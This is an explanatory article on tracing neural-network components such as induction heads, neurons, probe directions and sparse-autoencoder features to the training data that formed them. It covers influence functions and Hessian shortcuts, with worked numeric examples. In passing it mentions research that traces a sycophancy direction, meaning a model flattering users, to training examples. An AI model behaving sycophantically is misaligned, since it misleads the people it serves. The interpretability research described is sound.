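# Tracing neural-network components to training data: what attribution methods measure and how far they can be trusted

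## What it means to trace a component to its training data

Training-data attribution estimates how individual training examples, or groups of them, changed something measurable about a trained model. Most of this work starts with an answer the model gave and looks for the training data that influenced it. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a background page for the quanda software toolkit, lists debugging, dataset selection and machine unlearning among the uses of attribution. Some researchers now apply the same methods to a model's internal parts. Mechanistic interpretability studies those parts to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers in that field mostly examine finished models, and they can often describe what a part does without knowing which training data produced it.

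One of the best-studied parts of a language model is the induction head. Suppose a news story mentions "Marta Kowalska" in its first paragraph and "Marta" again in its fifth. An induction head raises the probability the model gives to "Kowalska" as the next word. More generally, in text of the form A B ... A, it raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are. Models learn this copying rule during training on text, so one can ask which text produced it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied this question in the four smallest models of Pythia, a family of open language models built for research on training.

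### Models, training and components

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its **weights** are the numbers that training adjusts, about 14 million in the smallest Pythia model and billions in a large one. The **loss** measures how badly the model predicted a given text, and is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. The **gradient** of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A **checkpoint** is a copy of all the weights saved at one step during training.

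**Activations** are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same once training is finished.

Most current language models are transformers, which compute in layers. An **attention head** is a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to one, and copies information from each in proportion to its share. Its query and key weight matrices determine where the attention goes, and its value and output weight matrices determine what gets copied. A **neuron** is a single unit in the other half of the layer, which transforms each position separately.

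Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers therefore also look for patterns spread across many neurons. A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input. If it succeeds, its coefficients define a direction in activation space that represents the property. A **sparse autoencoder** is a separately trained network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. With this method, researchers don't have to choose the properties in advance. Heads, neurons, directions and features all count as components.

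Induction takes two heads in sequence. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. At the second "Marta", the induction head attends to the position where "Marta" is recorded as the previous token. That position holds "Kowalska", which the head copies as its prediction for the next token.

### The ideal answer

In principle, the way to find out what a training example did to a component is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it, and subtract:

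effect of z = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without z)

D is the full training set, z is the example, and f is a number that describes the component, such as the average share of attention that an induction head puts on the correct earlier token. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as the classical definition of influence for any measurement of a trained model. As a hypothetical example, if a head scores 0.45 when a certain LaTeX file is in the training set and 0.44 when it is missing, the file's effect is +0.01. A positive effect means that the example strengthened the component. Researchers call the single-example version leave-one-out. The same definition applies to a group of, say, ten thousand examples, where the effect is the difference in f after retraining without the whole group. This need not equal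 the sum of the examples' separate effects.

Hardly anyone computes leave-one-out effects for every example, because a complete set for n examples requires n + 1 trained models, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). Chen and colleagues used an approximation that took 11.6 GPU-hours to score 1,024,000 training sequences for one head in the 14-million-weight Pythia model. Those sequences came only from the stretch of training in which the head formed, but computing their leave-one-out effects exactly would still have taken more than a million training runs.

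Even a million runs would not settle what effect z had, because training involves chance. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, and two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. A researcher can hold the seed fixed, train with and without z, and get a clean difference, but that difference may well change with another seed. The effect of an example is properly a comparison of two distributions, one over the models that training on D can yield and one over the models that training on D without z can yield.

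To get back to a single number, researchers usually average the difference over many seeds. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the number of runs per example grows at least with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making attribution more efficient, reports training GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, 2,550 times to check its scores against real removals. Those runs measured the average effect of removing each of 50 examples over 50 seeds, on a training set of only 1,024 sequences. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the noise of retraining often swamps the effect of removing one example.

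An average effect can also miss changes in how much results vary between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted models to a small artificial curve-fitting problem and found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. Ranking points by average effect puts a different one first. The corresponding case for a component would be an example that makes an induction head form less reliably but leaves its average strength about the same.

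Components are harder to compare across retrained models than outputs, which can be compared by giving each model the same prompt. If the initial weights differ, another head may do the copying, and "the score of head 3 in layer 3" then measures something unrelated. Changing the training data may be enough to cause this. In the 160-million-weight Pythia model, Chen and colleagues saw one head of the original induction group stop behaving like an induction head after an intervention, apparently because other heads had taken over its role. Before comparing runs, a researcher therefore has to decide whether f measures one numbered head or whichever head does the job best.

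Since the ideal is out of reach, practical methods estimate it. Influence functions, the most common family, use gradients to calculate what would happen if an example counted slightly more in training, without retraining the model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it. A score can be a poor estimate of the leave-one-out effect but a good estimate of a related quantity, so users can't judge its accuracy without specifying which quantity they want.

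### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Where does this come from?" can mean several things, and tools exist for each meaning. The table below applies four of these meanings to the induction head and the "Marta Kowalska" story.

| Question | How a researcher answers it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs activate the component most? | Run the finished model on many texts and rank them by the head's activity | Texts with repeats, including random strings that no model ever trained on |
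| Which component matters for an output? | Disable components and watch the output | The induction head, if "Kowalska" becomes less likely without it |
| Which training text resembles an output? | Search the training set for the same words or for similar internal representations | Pages that mention Marta Kowalska |
| Which training examples changed the component? | Retrain without them, or estimate the result | For one Pythia head, by Chen and colleagues' estimate, highly repetitive XML, LaTeX and code |

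People most easily confuse activation with formation, because both procedures produce a list of texts associated with a component. To measure an induction head, Chen and colleagues draw 8 to 20 random tokens, repeat the string once, and record how much attention the second copy pays to the matching places in the first. Induction heads respond strongly to these strings, but because the strings are random, practically none of them can have occurred in the training set, so they cannot have formed the head. The training sequences with the highest influence scores include XML files with recurring tags, database rows, LaTeX source, and one sequence that repeats "Aczg" over and over. Both lists contain repetition, and an XML file full of recurring tags would presumably activate the head too. But activating the finished head is not evidence that the file helped form it, which would require a counterfactual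 or an estimate of one.

Resemblance also misleads when a model does something more general than recite a passage. OLMoTrace, a tool that Barez and colleagues describe at length, searches trillions of tokens of training text for exact matches with a model's output. This makes it the right tool for detecting recitation, but much less useful for explaining general behavior. In one example from the survey, a prompt asked for a Chinese translation of a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog. Influence functions picked out a training document about a pop singer's career, written in alternating English and Chinese sentences. The document mentions neither dogs nor frisbees, but it shares the prompt's pattern of an English sentence followed by a Chinese one.

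*LoRIF* measures the gap between how relevant a training example looks and how much it affects the model, using outputs of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. It compares retrieval by the similarity of internal representations with LoGRA, an older gradient-based influence method. A language model rated the relevance of each top-ranked example to the query on a scale from 1 to 5, and similarity scored 2.83 against 2.49 for LoGRA. In a second test, OLMo was trained for one extra step on the retrieved examples, and the score was how much the probability of the query's answer rose. Similarity scored 0.144 on this test and LoGRA 0.546. Because the second test consists of a gradient step, it probably favours gradient-based methods, so the true gap may be smaller than these figures suggest.

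Interpretability researchers usually study how important a component is to the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues, for example, cite experiments by Crosbie and Shutova in which disabling induction heads made models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. This shows what the heads are useful for, which researchers can learn without looking at the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats component attribution and data attribution as versions of one problem. Both explain a given output by assigning scores, component attribution to parts of the model and data attribution to training examples. Tracing a component to its training data does not quite fit either description, because it scores training examples to explain a part of the model rather than an output.

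### Two ways a component enters the calculation

A component can be the thing measured, in which case it supplies f, the number whose dependence on the training data we want to measure. For example, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) trains a linear probe for a concept at some layer of an image model, then examines which of the model's original training images mattered most for the probe's predictions.

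A component can also determine which weight changes an influence calculation includes. A training example moves nearly every weight in a model at least slightly, and the calculation can include all of that movement or only the movement of chosen weights, called the counted weights. This choice is independent of f. One can measure an ordinary output and count only the weights of certain layers, as Grosse and colleagues did in 2023 when they traced the likelihood of a model's outputs through only its neuron layers. One can also measure a head's behaviour and count every weight in the model.

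Chen and colleagues use the component both to define f and to choose which weights count. For a previous-token head, f is the head's average attention to the previous token, and only its query and key matrices count, since those determine where attention goes. For an induction head, f is the head's direct contribution to predicting the correct copy, and all four of its matrices count.

Counting only a component's own weights leaves out indirect effects, as the two-head arrangement shows. Suppose a training example sharpened the previous-token head but did nothing to the induction head's own matrices. The induction head would receive better records from the earlier layer and copy more reliably. Retraining without the example would reveal this, because every weight is free to change, but a score that counts only the induction head's weights would be zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this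 omission. They reply that adding up influence along the whole path would bring in a good deal of noise and make it impossible to tell which of the two heads an example had acted on. That is a fair reason for the choice, but it means a low score under their method shows only that the example did not act through the counted weights, and the example may still have helped the induction head form.

Researchers who attribute a component to data have to make these choices in order. They first express the component as a number f that has a gradient. They then choose the estimator and which weights to count. Next, they choose the checkpoint or stretch of training at which to apply them, since later training data may have had little effect on a head that formed early. The resulting scores are predictions about retraining, and they need to be tested against actual retraining before anyone uses the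 top-ranked texts to explain the component. Studies of attention heads, of concept directions and sparse features, and of whole sections of a training corpus have made these choices differently.

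## Turning what a component does into a number

When one training example counts slightly more, the model's weights shift, and the shifted weights change f. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes is the dot product of two long vectors, each with one entry per counted weight:

rate of change of f = (gradient of f) · (rate of change of the weights)

The rate of change of the weights depends on the training example and the training loss, not on what f measures. The component enters only through the gradient of f. So f must have a gradient, and two measures of what sounds like the same behavior will rank the training data differently if their gradients point in different directions.

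Many natural descriptions of a component can't serve as f because they don't vary smoothly with the weights. For example, a head either counts as an induction head or doesn't, and a tiny change in the weights almost never flips the answer, so the gradient is zero and every training example would score zero. The head's average attention to the correct token does vary smoothly, so it can serve as f. Adding a constant to f changes no scores, and doubling f doubles them all without changing their order. If f is a loss, a positive score means that the example made the model worse.

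The calculation also works when f is not a loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as any differentiable quantity that captures the behavior of interest, and notes that most earlier work used the loss on a query. *Pair the Dots* (2020), an early exception, computes the influence of training examples on a saliency score, which measures how much one input word contributed to a prediction.

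### Attention heads

Chen and colleagues specify a target in three parts. A **monitoring metric** locates the component and shows when it forms during training. The counted weights are a **set of weights** belonging to the component. A **probe function** and its inputs define f. The metric and the probe can be the same formula, but only the probe needs a gradient, since researchers only compute the metric's value at each checkpoint.

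For a previous-token head the two are essentially the same. The probe runs the model on M random sequences of T tokens and averages the attention that each token pays to the one before it:

f_prev = average of A(t, t−1) over all M sequences and all positions t = 2, ..., T

A(t, t−1) is the share of attention that the head at position t puts on position t−1. The weights are the query and key matrices.

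Chen and colleagues average A, the share of attention a head puts on the previous token, but one could instead average log A. The head computes a raw score for each earlier position and converts the scores into shares. A changes with its raw score at the rate A(1−A), which peaks when A is one half, while log A changes at the rate 1−A, which is largest when A is near zero. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the previous token at one position and only 0.05 at another. Averaging A gives the first position about five times the influence of the second (0.25 against 0.0475), whereas averaging log A gives the second almost twice the influence of the first (0.95 against 0.5). Training examples that strengthen the head's attention where it is weak would therefore tend to rank higher under the logarithm.

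Induction heads need more, because they do two things. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined them by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues use prefix matching as the metric and copying as the probe:

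f_ind = average over sequences of Σₜ ⟨r(t), u(y(t))⟩

Here r(t) is the vector that the head outputs at position t. The copy target y(t) is the token that immediately followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The model uses the vector u(y) to compute the logit of token y, so the dot product ⟨r, u⟩ is the head's direct contribution to that logit. The sum runs over every position that has a copy target.

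In the sequence K M P T K M P T, the first four tokens have no earlier occurrence, so we leave them out. The head's output is an attention-weighted sum over positions, so its contribution at each remaining position is roughly the attention on the correct position multiplied by how much the information copied from there changes the target's logit. The numbers below are invented, and we assume that attention to other positions doesn't affect the target's logit.

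| Current token | Earlier occurrence | Copy target | Attention on the target's position | Push per unit of attention | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (position 5) | position 1 | M (position 2) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| M (position 6) | position 2 | P (position 3) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| P (position 7) | position 3 | T (position 4) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| T (position 8) | position 4 | K (position 5) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

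The probe for this sequence is 3.5. The prefix-matching metric, which averages the attention at positions 5, 6 and 7, is 0.53. It leaves out position 8 because that position's target lies in the second copy. If a training example changes only what the head copies and doubles the push, the probe rises to 7.0 and the metric stays at 0.53. An example that sharpens the attention raises both. This is why all four of the head's matrices count for an induction head.

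Researchers disagree about whether copying needs to be measured. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that prefix matching is enough to identify induction heads, because a high prefix-matching score is specific to them, while less relevant heads also tend to copy. About 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model, score 0.3 or more on their measure. But a measure that identifies the right head can still be a poor target for attribution. When Chen and colleagues replaced their probe with an attention-only version, the training examples selected with it had a weaker effect on the head in retraining.

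### Probes that reward the wrong thing

Using random tokens as probe inputs helps separate a head's general copying ability from its response to particular words. Suppose the probe inputs were news stories and f was the head's contribution to the correct surname. A training text full of "Marta Kowalska" could raise f by strengthening the head's output for that one name, without making the head better at copying anything else. Over many random sequences, gains tied to particular tokens mostly average out. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses random tokens for a similar reason, to avoid confounds from ordinary token statistics.

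A probe made of random tokens can detect only the functions that random tokens trigger. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads that copy whole words. When a word spans several tokens, these heads attend to its last token, while an ordinary induction head attends to the next token it is about to copy. A random sequence contains no words, so an attribution study that used the standard random-token probe would tend to miss the training data that gave rise to the word-copying heads.

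A probe can also give a high score to a different kind of head. For example, one head might spread its attention evenly and copy everything it attends to. At position 5 in the example, it would put 0.2 of its attention on each of the five positions so far. With a push of 2.0, it would contribute 0.4 towards M, a third of the real induction head's 1.2, without matching anything. This happens in real models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measured how much each head in GPT-2 small contributed to the next token on repeated random sequences. The two induction heads it examined were among the top 20 contributors, but so were heads with other functions. Most of the "name movers", which copy names in ordinary sentences, also appeared to push towards the next token.

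Chen and colleagues guard against this by first choosing the head by its attention pattern, then probing only that head. This is a good but incomplete safeguard, because a training example can still raise f by making the chosen head copy less selectively. Subtracting the head's average contribution to the other tokens in the block would help, and the evenly spread head in the example would then score zero.

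Attention metrics have the reverse problem, because they can fall while the model keeps the function. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised models during training for high prefix-matching scores. At two penalty strengths the scores fell and the models still learned to repeat random sequences, in at least one case by attending to positions one step away from the usual ones. A metric that tolerated such offsets would also count "anti-induction" as induction. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) separates the two. In anti-induction, a head attends to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. For the K at position 5, the head would attend to position 1 instead of position 2.

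### Neurons, directions and features

For a neuron, Chen and colleagues propose using its activation on inputs that trigger it as f, and they count both its input and output weights as its parameters. Their retraining experiments cover only heads. The output weights act only after the activation is computed, so the gradient of f with respect to them is zero, and including them adds nothing unless the estimator models how they interact with the input weights. A researcher studying the neuron's effect on the output needs a different f, such as its contribution to a particular logit.

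A concept direction gives perhaps the simplest target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take a fixed vector v, for instance from a linear probe for sycophancy, and define

f_v(x) = ⟨v, a(x)⟩

where a(x) is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer on input x. The derivative of f with respect to the activations is v itself, whatever the input. The input still matters, because it determines how a change in the weights would move the activations. The probe inputs are therefore part of the target here as well. Kowal and colleagues use responses from the fine-tuned model that scored highest for the trait, and average the gradients over them. One weakness of a plain projection is that it also rises when activation vectors simply get longer, so a training example can score well without making the concept any more prominent relative to everything else.

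A sparse-autoencoder (SAE) feature resembles a concept direction, except that it is active only when its score is high enough. The encoder computes this score from the activations as w·a(x) + b. A common design sets the cutoff at zero, while another, JumpReLU, learns a separate cutoff for each feature (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Below the cutoff, the feature's activation stays at exactly zero under any small change in the weights, so its gradient is also zero.

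This failure is easy to overlook because the calculation runs normally and returns zero for every training example. It is also likely. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use an SAE with 12,288 features, of which about 40 are active per token. The average feature is therefore active on about one token in 300, and would probably be inactive on all of a handful of random tokens. The obvious fix is to choose inputs that activate the feature. Using the encoder score without the cutoff as f also works, but it credits training examples that raise the score from −5 to −4.9, even though the feature stays inactive.

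The problem is worse for TopK SAEs, which keep the k features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores. A gradient is computed with this selection held fixed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighbouring layers and found that zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74 to 89% of cases. Zeroing a feature is a much larger change than reweighting one training example, so this result doesn't show that single-example scores are wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about predicting the effect of removing thousands of examples.

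Activation may also be the wrong thing to measure. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, predicted whether switching off a feature would push a model's output up or down. When switching it off had any effect, predictions from the gradient of the output had the right sign 91–97% of the time. Predictions from a linear probe on feature activations were right 17–35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their experiments don't involve training data, but they matter for the choice of f, because the texts that made a feature fire more often may not be the ones that gave it its effect on the output. A researcher can target the effect instead, but this requires computing second derivatives, because that f is itself built from a gradient.

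### A dictionary trained after the model

Heads and neurons are made of weights that the training text adjusted directly. To get an SAE's weights, researchers run the trained model over a body of text, record its activations, and train the SAE to reconstruct them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives a typical loss:

SAE loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is an activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, z lists the feature activations, and λ sets the penalty for having many features active. This loss does not include next-token prediction, and the model's training examples never updated the SAE's weights.

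Chen and colleagues list a feature's encoder and decoder weights as the ones to count when scoring training examples. Taken literally, this gives every example a score of zero. The score depends on the gradient of the example's loss with respect to those weights, and that gradient is zero because the language model computes the loss without using the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

Inserting the SAE into the model doesn't make the idea work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this for a different purpose, replacing x with x̂ + e, where e is the reconstruction error, so that the model's output stays the same. Recomputing e whenever the SAE changes keeps the sum equal to x, so the gradient is still zero. If e is held fixed, the gradient is usually not zero, but it describes how the loss would respond to editing the SAE's dictionary, which didn't happen during pretraining.

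A researcher can still attribute the activation of a fixed feature by freezing the encoder and taking the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to the language model's weights in the layers that feed the encoder. The resulting ranking shows which training examples changed the model in ways that make the feature activate more strongly on the probe inputs. Kowal and colleagues do this, using SAE features as another source of v. Habibi and colleagues estimate a similar quantity for fine-tuning by direct measurement. They record the model's activations on a set of prompts before and after one gradient step on a training example, then convert the difference into changes in feature activation. They count features that were inactive at the start as unchanged.

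Using a fixed SAE also has limits. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE trained before fine-tuning can't capture features that emerge during it. A study of pretraining would have the opposite problem, since the SAE is trained on the finished model and a feature may not correspond to anything in particular at an early checkpoint.

The dictionary also has training data, the texts whose activations the SAE learned to reconstruct. An influence calculation that used the SAE's weights and loss instead of the language model's could investigate why the dictionary has a feature for, say, LaTeX. That is a reasonable question about the dictionary, but the answer might change with a bigger dictionary or another random seed even if the language model stayed the same. To find out how leaving some LaTeX files out of pretraining would have affected the feature, researchers would have to retrain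 the language model without them, train a new SAE on it, and look for the feature's counterpart, which might not exist.

### Component or output loss

The usual alternative is to let f be the loss on a chosen piece of text. This requires no theory of the model's internals, and if the calculation includes every weight, it covers every way a training example could have affected the output. The loss also measures something users care about.

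But the loss on a text depends on all of that text's properties. Kowal and colleagues point out that a sycophantic answer could take many forms, and that each also has a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Training examples that share those incidental properties can outrank the ones that taught the model to flatter. A concept direction lets the researcher specify the property in advance, but the quality of the ranking then depends on how well the direction represents that property.

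Researchers can narrow an output target without looking inside the model. Sindlinger and colleagues compare pairs of sentences that differ in a single property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They compute a training example's influence on each sentence and subtract one from the other, so the effects of whatever the sentences share should largely cancel. This may well make a component target unnecessary for a point of grammar. It's harder to think of a matching pair for sycophancy, and even a perfect contrast doesn't show which part of the model changed.

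A component target leaves out the rest of the model. If f is one head's copying score, a training example gets full credit for strengthening that head even when other heads already did the copying and the output barely changed. Component targets and loss targets can therefore give quite different results. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that when 3% of the training tokens came from repeated data, prefix matching dropped to the level expected of a model half the size, while the general test loss was only as bad as that of a model 1.15 times smaller. Tracking the loss alone would have missed most of the damage to the induction heads. Scoring the same training examples against both targets can separate texts that strengthened a head from texts that improved predictions some other way.

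## Influence functions, and what changes when only some weights are counted

Influence functions give the second factor in the chain rule, the rate at which the weights move when one training example counts slightly more. They do this by calculating where the minimum of the training loss would move. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few data points can distort an estimate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, trace it to Hampel's 1974 work and credit Koh and Liang with introducing it to deep learning in 2017.

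### Deriving the score

Write θ for the weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Its minimum lies at slightly different weights, θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

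∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

For small ε the new minimum is close to the old one, and near θ* the gradient of J is roughly a linear function of the distance moved:

∇J(θ(ε)) ≈ ∇J(θ*) + H (θ(ε) − θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j grows. The term ∇J(θ*) is zero because θ* is a minimum. Substituting the rest into the previous equation, and dropping terms of order ε², leaves

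H (θ(ε) − θ*) + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0

Multiplying by H⁻¹ and dividing by ε gives the rate of change of the weights, −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). The dot product with the gradient of f is the influence score:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The example's gradient acts like a force on the weights, and H like the stiffness of springs holding them in place. The same force moves the weights further in directions where doing so barely raises the loss on the rest of the training data.

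A positive score means that giving z more weight raises f. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, omits the minus sign and uses a loss as the target, so a positive score there means that the example lowered that loss.

To get from extra weight to removal, note that z already has weight 1/N in J. Removing it means setting ε = −1/N:

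change in f when z is removed ≈ −I(z, f) / N

The remaining loss is the sum over the other N − 1 examples, divided by N instead of N − 1. This constant factor doesn't change where the minimum is. If an example has a score of +0.33 in a training set of 1,000, removing it should therefore lower f by about 0.00033, and adding a second copy should raise f by the same amount. The two predicted changes are the same size because the method uses a straight-line approximation. The true effects of adding and removing an example may differ.

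A model with two weights is enough to see the formula at work. Let

H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],  ∇f = (1, 0),  ∇L(z) = (1, 3)

so that f depends only on the first weight. The inverse of H is ⅓ [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], and H⁻¹∇L(z) = (−1/3, 5/3). Giving z more weight therefore moves the first weight up at a rate of 1/3 and the second weight down at a rate of 5/3. The score is +0.33.

### The cost of the Hessian

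H has a row and a column for every counted weight. For the 14 million weights of the smallest Pythia model, it has about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up nearly 800 terabytes at four bytes per entry. A single layer that maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers has 589,824 weights, so its Hessian has about 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries.

A researcher usually has a few targets and millions of training examples, so it saves computation to calculate H⁻¹∇f once per target and then take its dot product with each training gradient. But older methods approximated H⁻¹∇f with an iterative procedure that often needed thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and they had to start again for every new target.

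Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (**K-FAC**), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, makes the matrix itself smaller. It first replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. For a language model, multiplying each gradient by its transpose and averaging the results gives G, provided the target tokens are sampled from the model's predictions rather than taken from the training text.

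K-FAC then treats each layer separately. In a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient for one token is a grid of products, each an output gradient gᵢ times an input xⱼ. If inputs and output gradients are independent, the average of such products is the product of their averages, and the layer's block of G becomes

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of xxᵀ and S = average of ggᵀ

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the 768-by-768 layer, A and S are both 768 by 768, so together they have about 1.2 million entries, compared with 3.5 × 10¹¹ in the large matrix. Inverting the large matrix only requires inverting A and S.

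Inputs and output gradients are not independent, so Grosse and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, used EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC. The eigenvectors of A and S define 768 input directions and 768 output directions. K-FAC sets the curvature for each pair of input and output directions by multiplying two averages. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the curvature of each pair from actual gradients.

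Suppose that along one input direction x is 2 for half the tokens and 0 for the rest, and that g behaves the same way along one output direction. Both mean squares are 2, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 4, their product. But the mean of x²g² is 8 if the nonzero values always occur at the same tokens, and 0 if they never do. EK-FAC gives the correct value in both cases, but requires storing one more number for every weight in the layer.

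The correction matters more for text, because the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues point out that the curvature for T tokens is T times that of one token if the terms in the sum are unrelated, and T² times if they are identical. For a sequence of 512 tokens, these differ by a factor of 512. The team estimates the directions as if tokens were independent, then uses the gradients of whole sequences to measure the curvature along those directions. EK-FAC still ignores all interactions between layers and between one pair of directions and another.

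**Random projection** shrinks the gradients instead. As Park and colleagues explain, TRAK, a 2023 method from another group, multiplies every gradient by a random matrix P that turns d numbers into a much smaller number k. The score becomes

−(Pᵀ∇f)ᵀ (PᵀHP)⁻¹ (Pᵀ∇L(z))

If k were 4,096, projection would shrink a gradient of 14 million entries to 4,096 numbers, and the projected Hessian would have about 17 million entries. Researchers can store the short gradients and reuse them for new targets. TrackStar, a later method, also uses projected gradients. Projection keeps at least some of the interactions between layers but loses any movement of the weights outside the k chosen directions. If P mixes all the weights together, researchers also can't tell which layer or head a score came from.

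Replacing H with the identity matrix takes the least compute. The score is then the negative dot product of the two gradients. Up to a step size, this is the effect on f of one plain gradient step on z. Some methods add up such terms over many checkpoints. The identity approximation discards curvature, so it ignores how strongly the other training data constrain each weight and how a change in one weight can offset a change in another. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, it was less accurate than EK-FAC.

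Most practical calculations also add a constant λ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix H. This **damping** keeps the inverse from becoming very large in directions where the loss is almost flat. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. As λ grows, H matters less, and the ranking of examples approaches the one you would get by replacing H with the identity matrix.

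The table applies these shortcuts to the two-weight example, treating each weight as a layer of its own.

| Calculation | What it ignores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | Nothing | +0.33 |
| Full Hessian, damping of 0.2 | A little of the curvature | +0.21 |
| Full Hessian, damping of 1 | More of the curvature | 0.00 |
| Layer by layer, as in K-FAC and EK-FAC | Interactions between the weights | −0.50 |
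| Projection onto the direction (1, 1) | Movement in other directions | −0.67 |
| Projection onto the direction (1, −1) | Movement in other directions | +1.00 |
| Identity matrix | All curvature | −1.00 |

This example exaggerates the problem because the two weights interact strongly and a projection to one dimension is far cruder than anything a researcher would use. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that a shortcut keeps the sign of a score, and damping can change the sign even when the Hessian is exact.

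Even when the inverse takes little compute, computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes as much compute as the pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried searching only the 10,000 sequences whose informative words overlapped most with the prompt's, but this misses sequences that influence the model without sharing the prompt's wording. As an alternative, they computed each training gradient once and used it for many targets at the same time. They compressed the targets' gradients to fit them in memory, which changed the scores very little.

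### Counting only some of the weights

To count only some of the weights, one keeps their entries in the two gradients and their block of H, and drops everything else. This is a projection too, with P chosen to pick out particular weights. In the example, counting only the first weight gives

−1 × ½ × 1 = −0.50

The full score said that z raises f, and the restricted score says that z lowers it.

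The reversal comes from the way the first weight adjusts to the second. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the distances the two weights move. At the new minimum, the slope along the first weight must be zero, which requires

2δ₁ + δ₂ + ε = 0

If the second weight is held fixed, δ₂ = 0 and the first weight falls by 0.50ε. If the second weight can move, z lowers it by 1.67ε, which in turn raises the first weight by 0.83ε. The direct effect of −0.50 and this adjustment of +0.83 add up to the full score of +0.33.

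The restricted score correctly measures how f would change if we retrained only the counted weights without z and froze the rest. This is narrower than the effect of retraining the whole model without z, which lets every weight change.

An uncounted weight can cause this kind of adjustment even if f doesn't depend on it, as with the second weight in the example. Something similar could happen to an induction head if a training file strengthens a second head that also copies. The first head then has less copying left to do and may weaken during training, although its own output doesn't depend on the second head's weights. A score that counts only the first head's weights leaves out this effect.

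Uncounted weights can also affect f directly. If the gradient of f in the example is instead (1, 1), f depends on both weights and the full score is −1.33. Counting only the first weight still gives −0.50, which now has the right sign but misses more than half of the effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this omission in their method, Mechanistic Data Attribution, for the case where a previous-token head feeds an induction head. They leave separating direct from indirect effects to future work.

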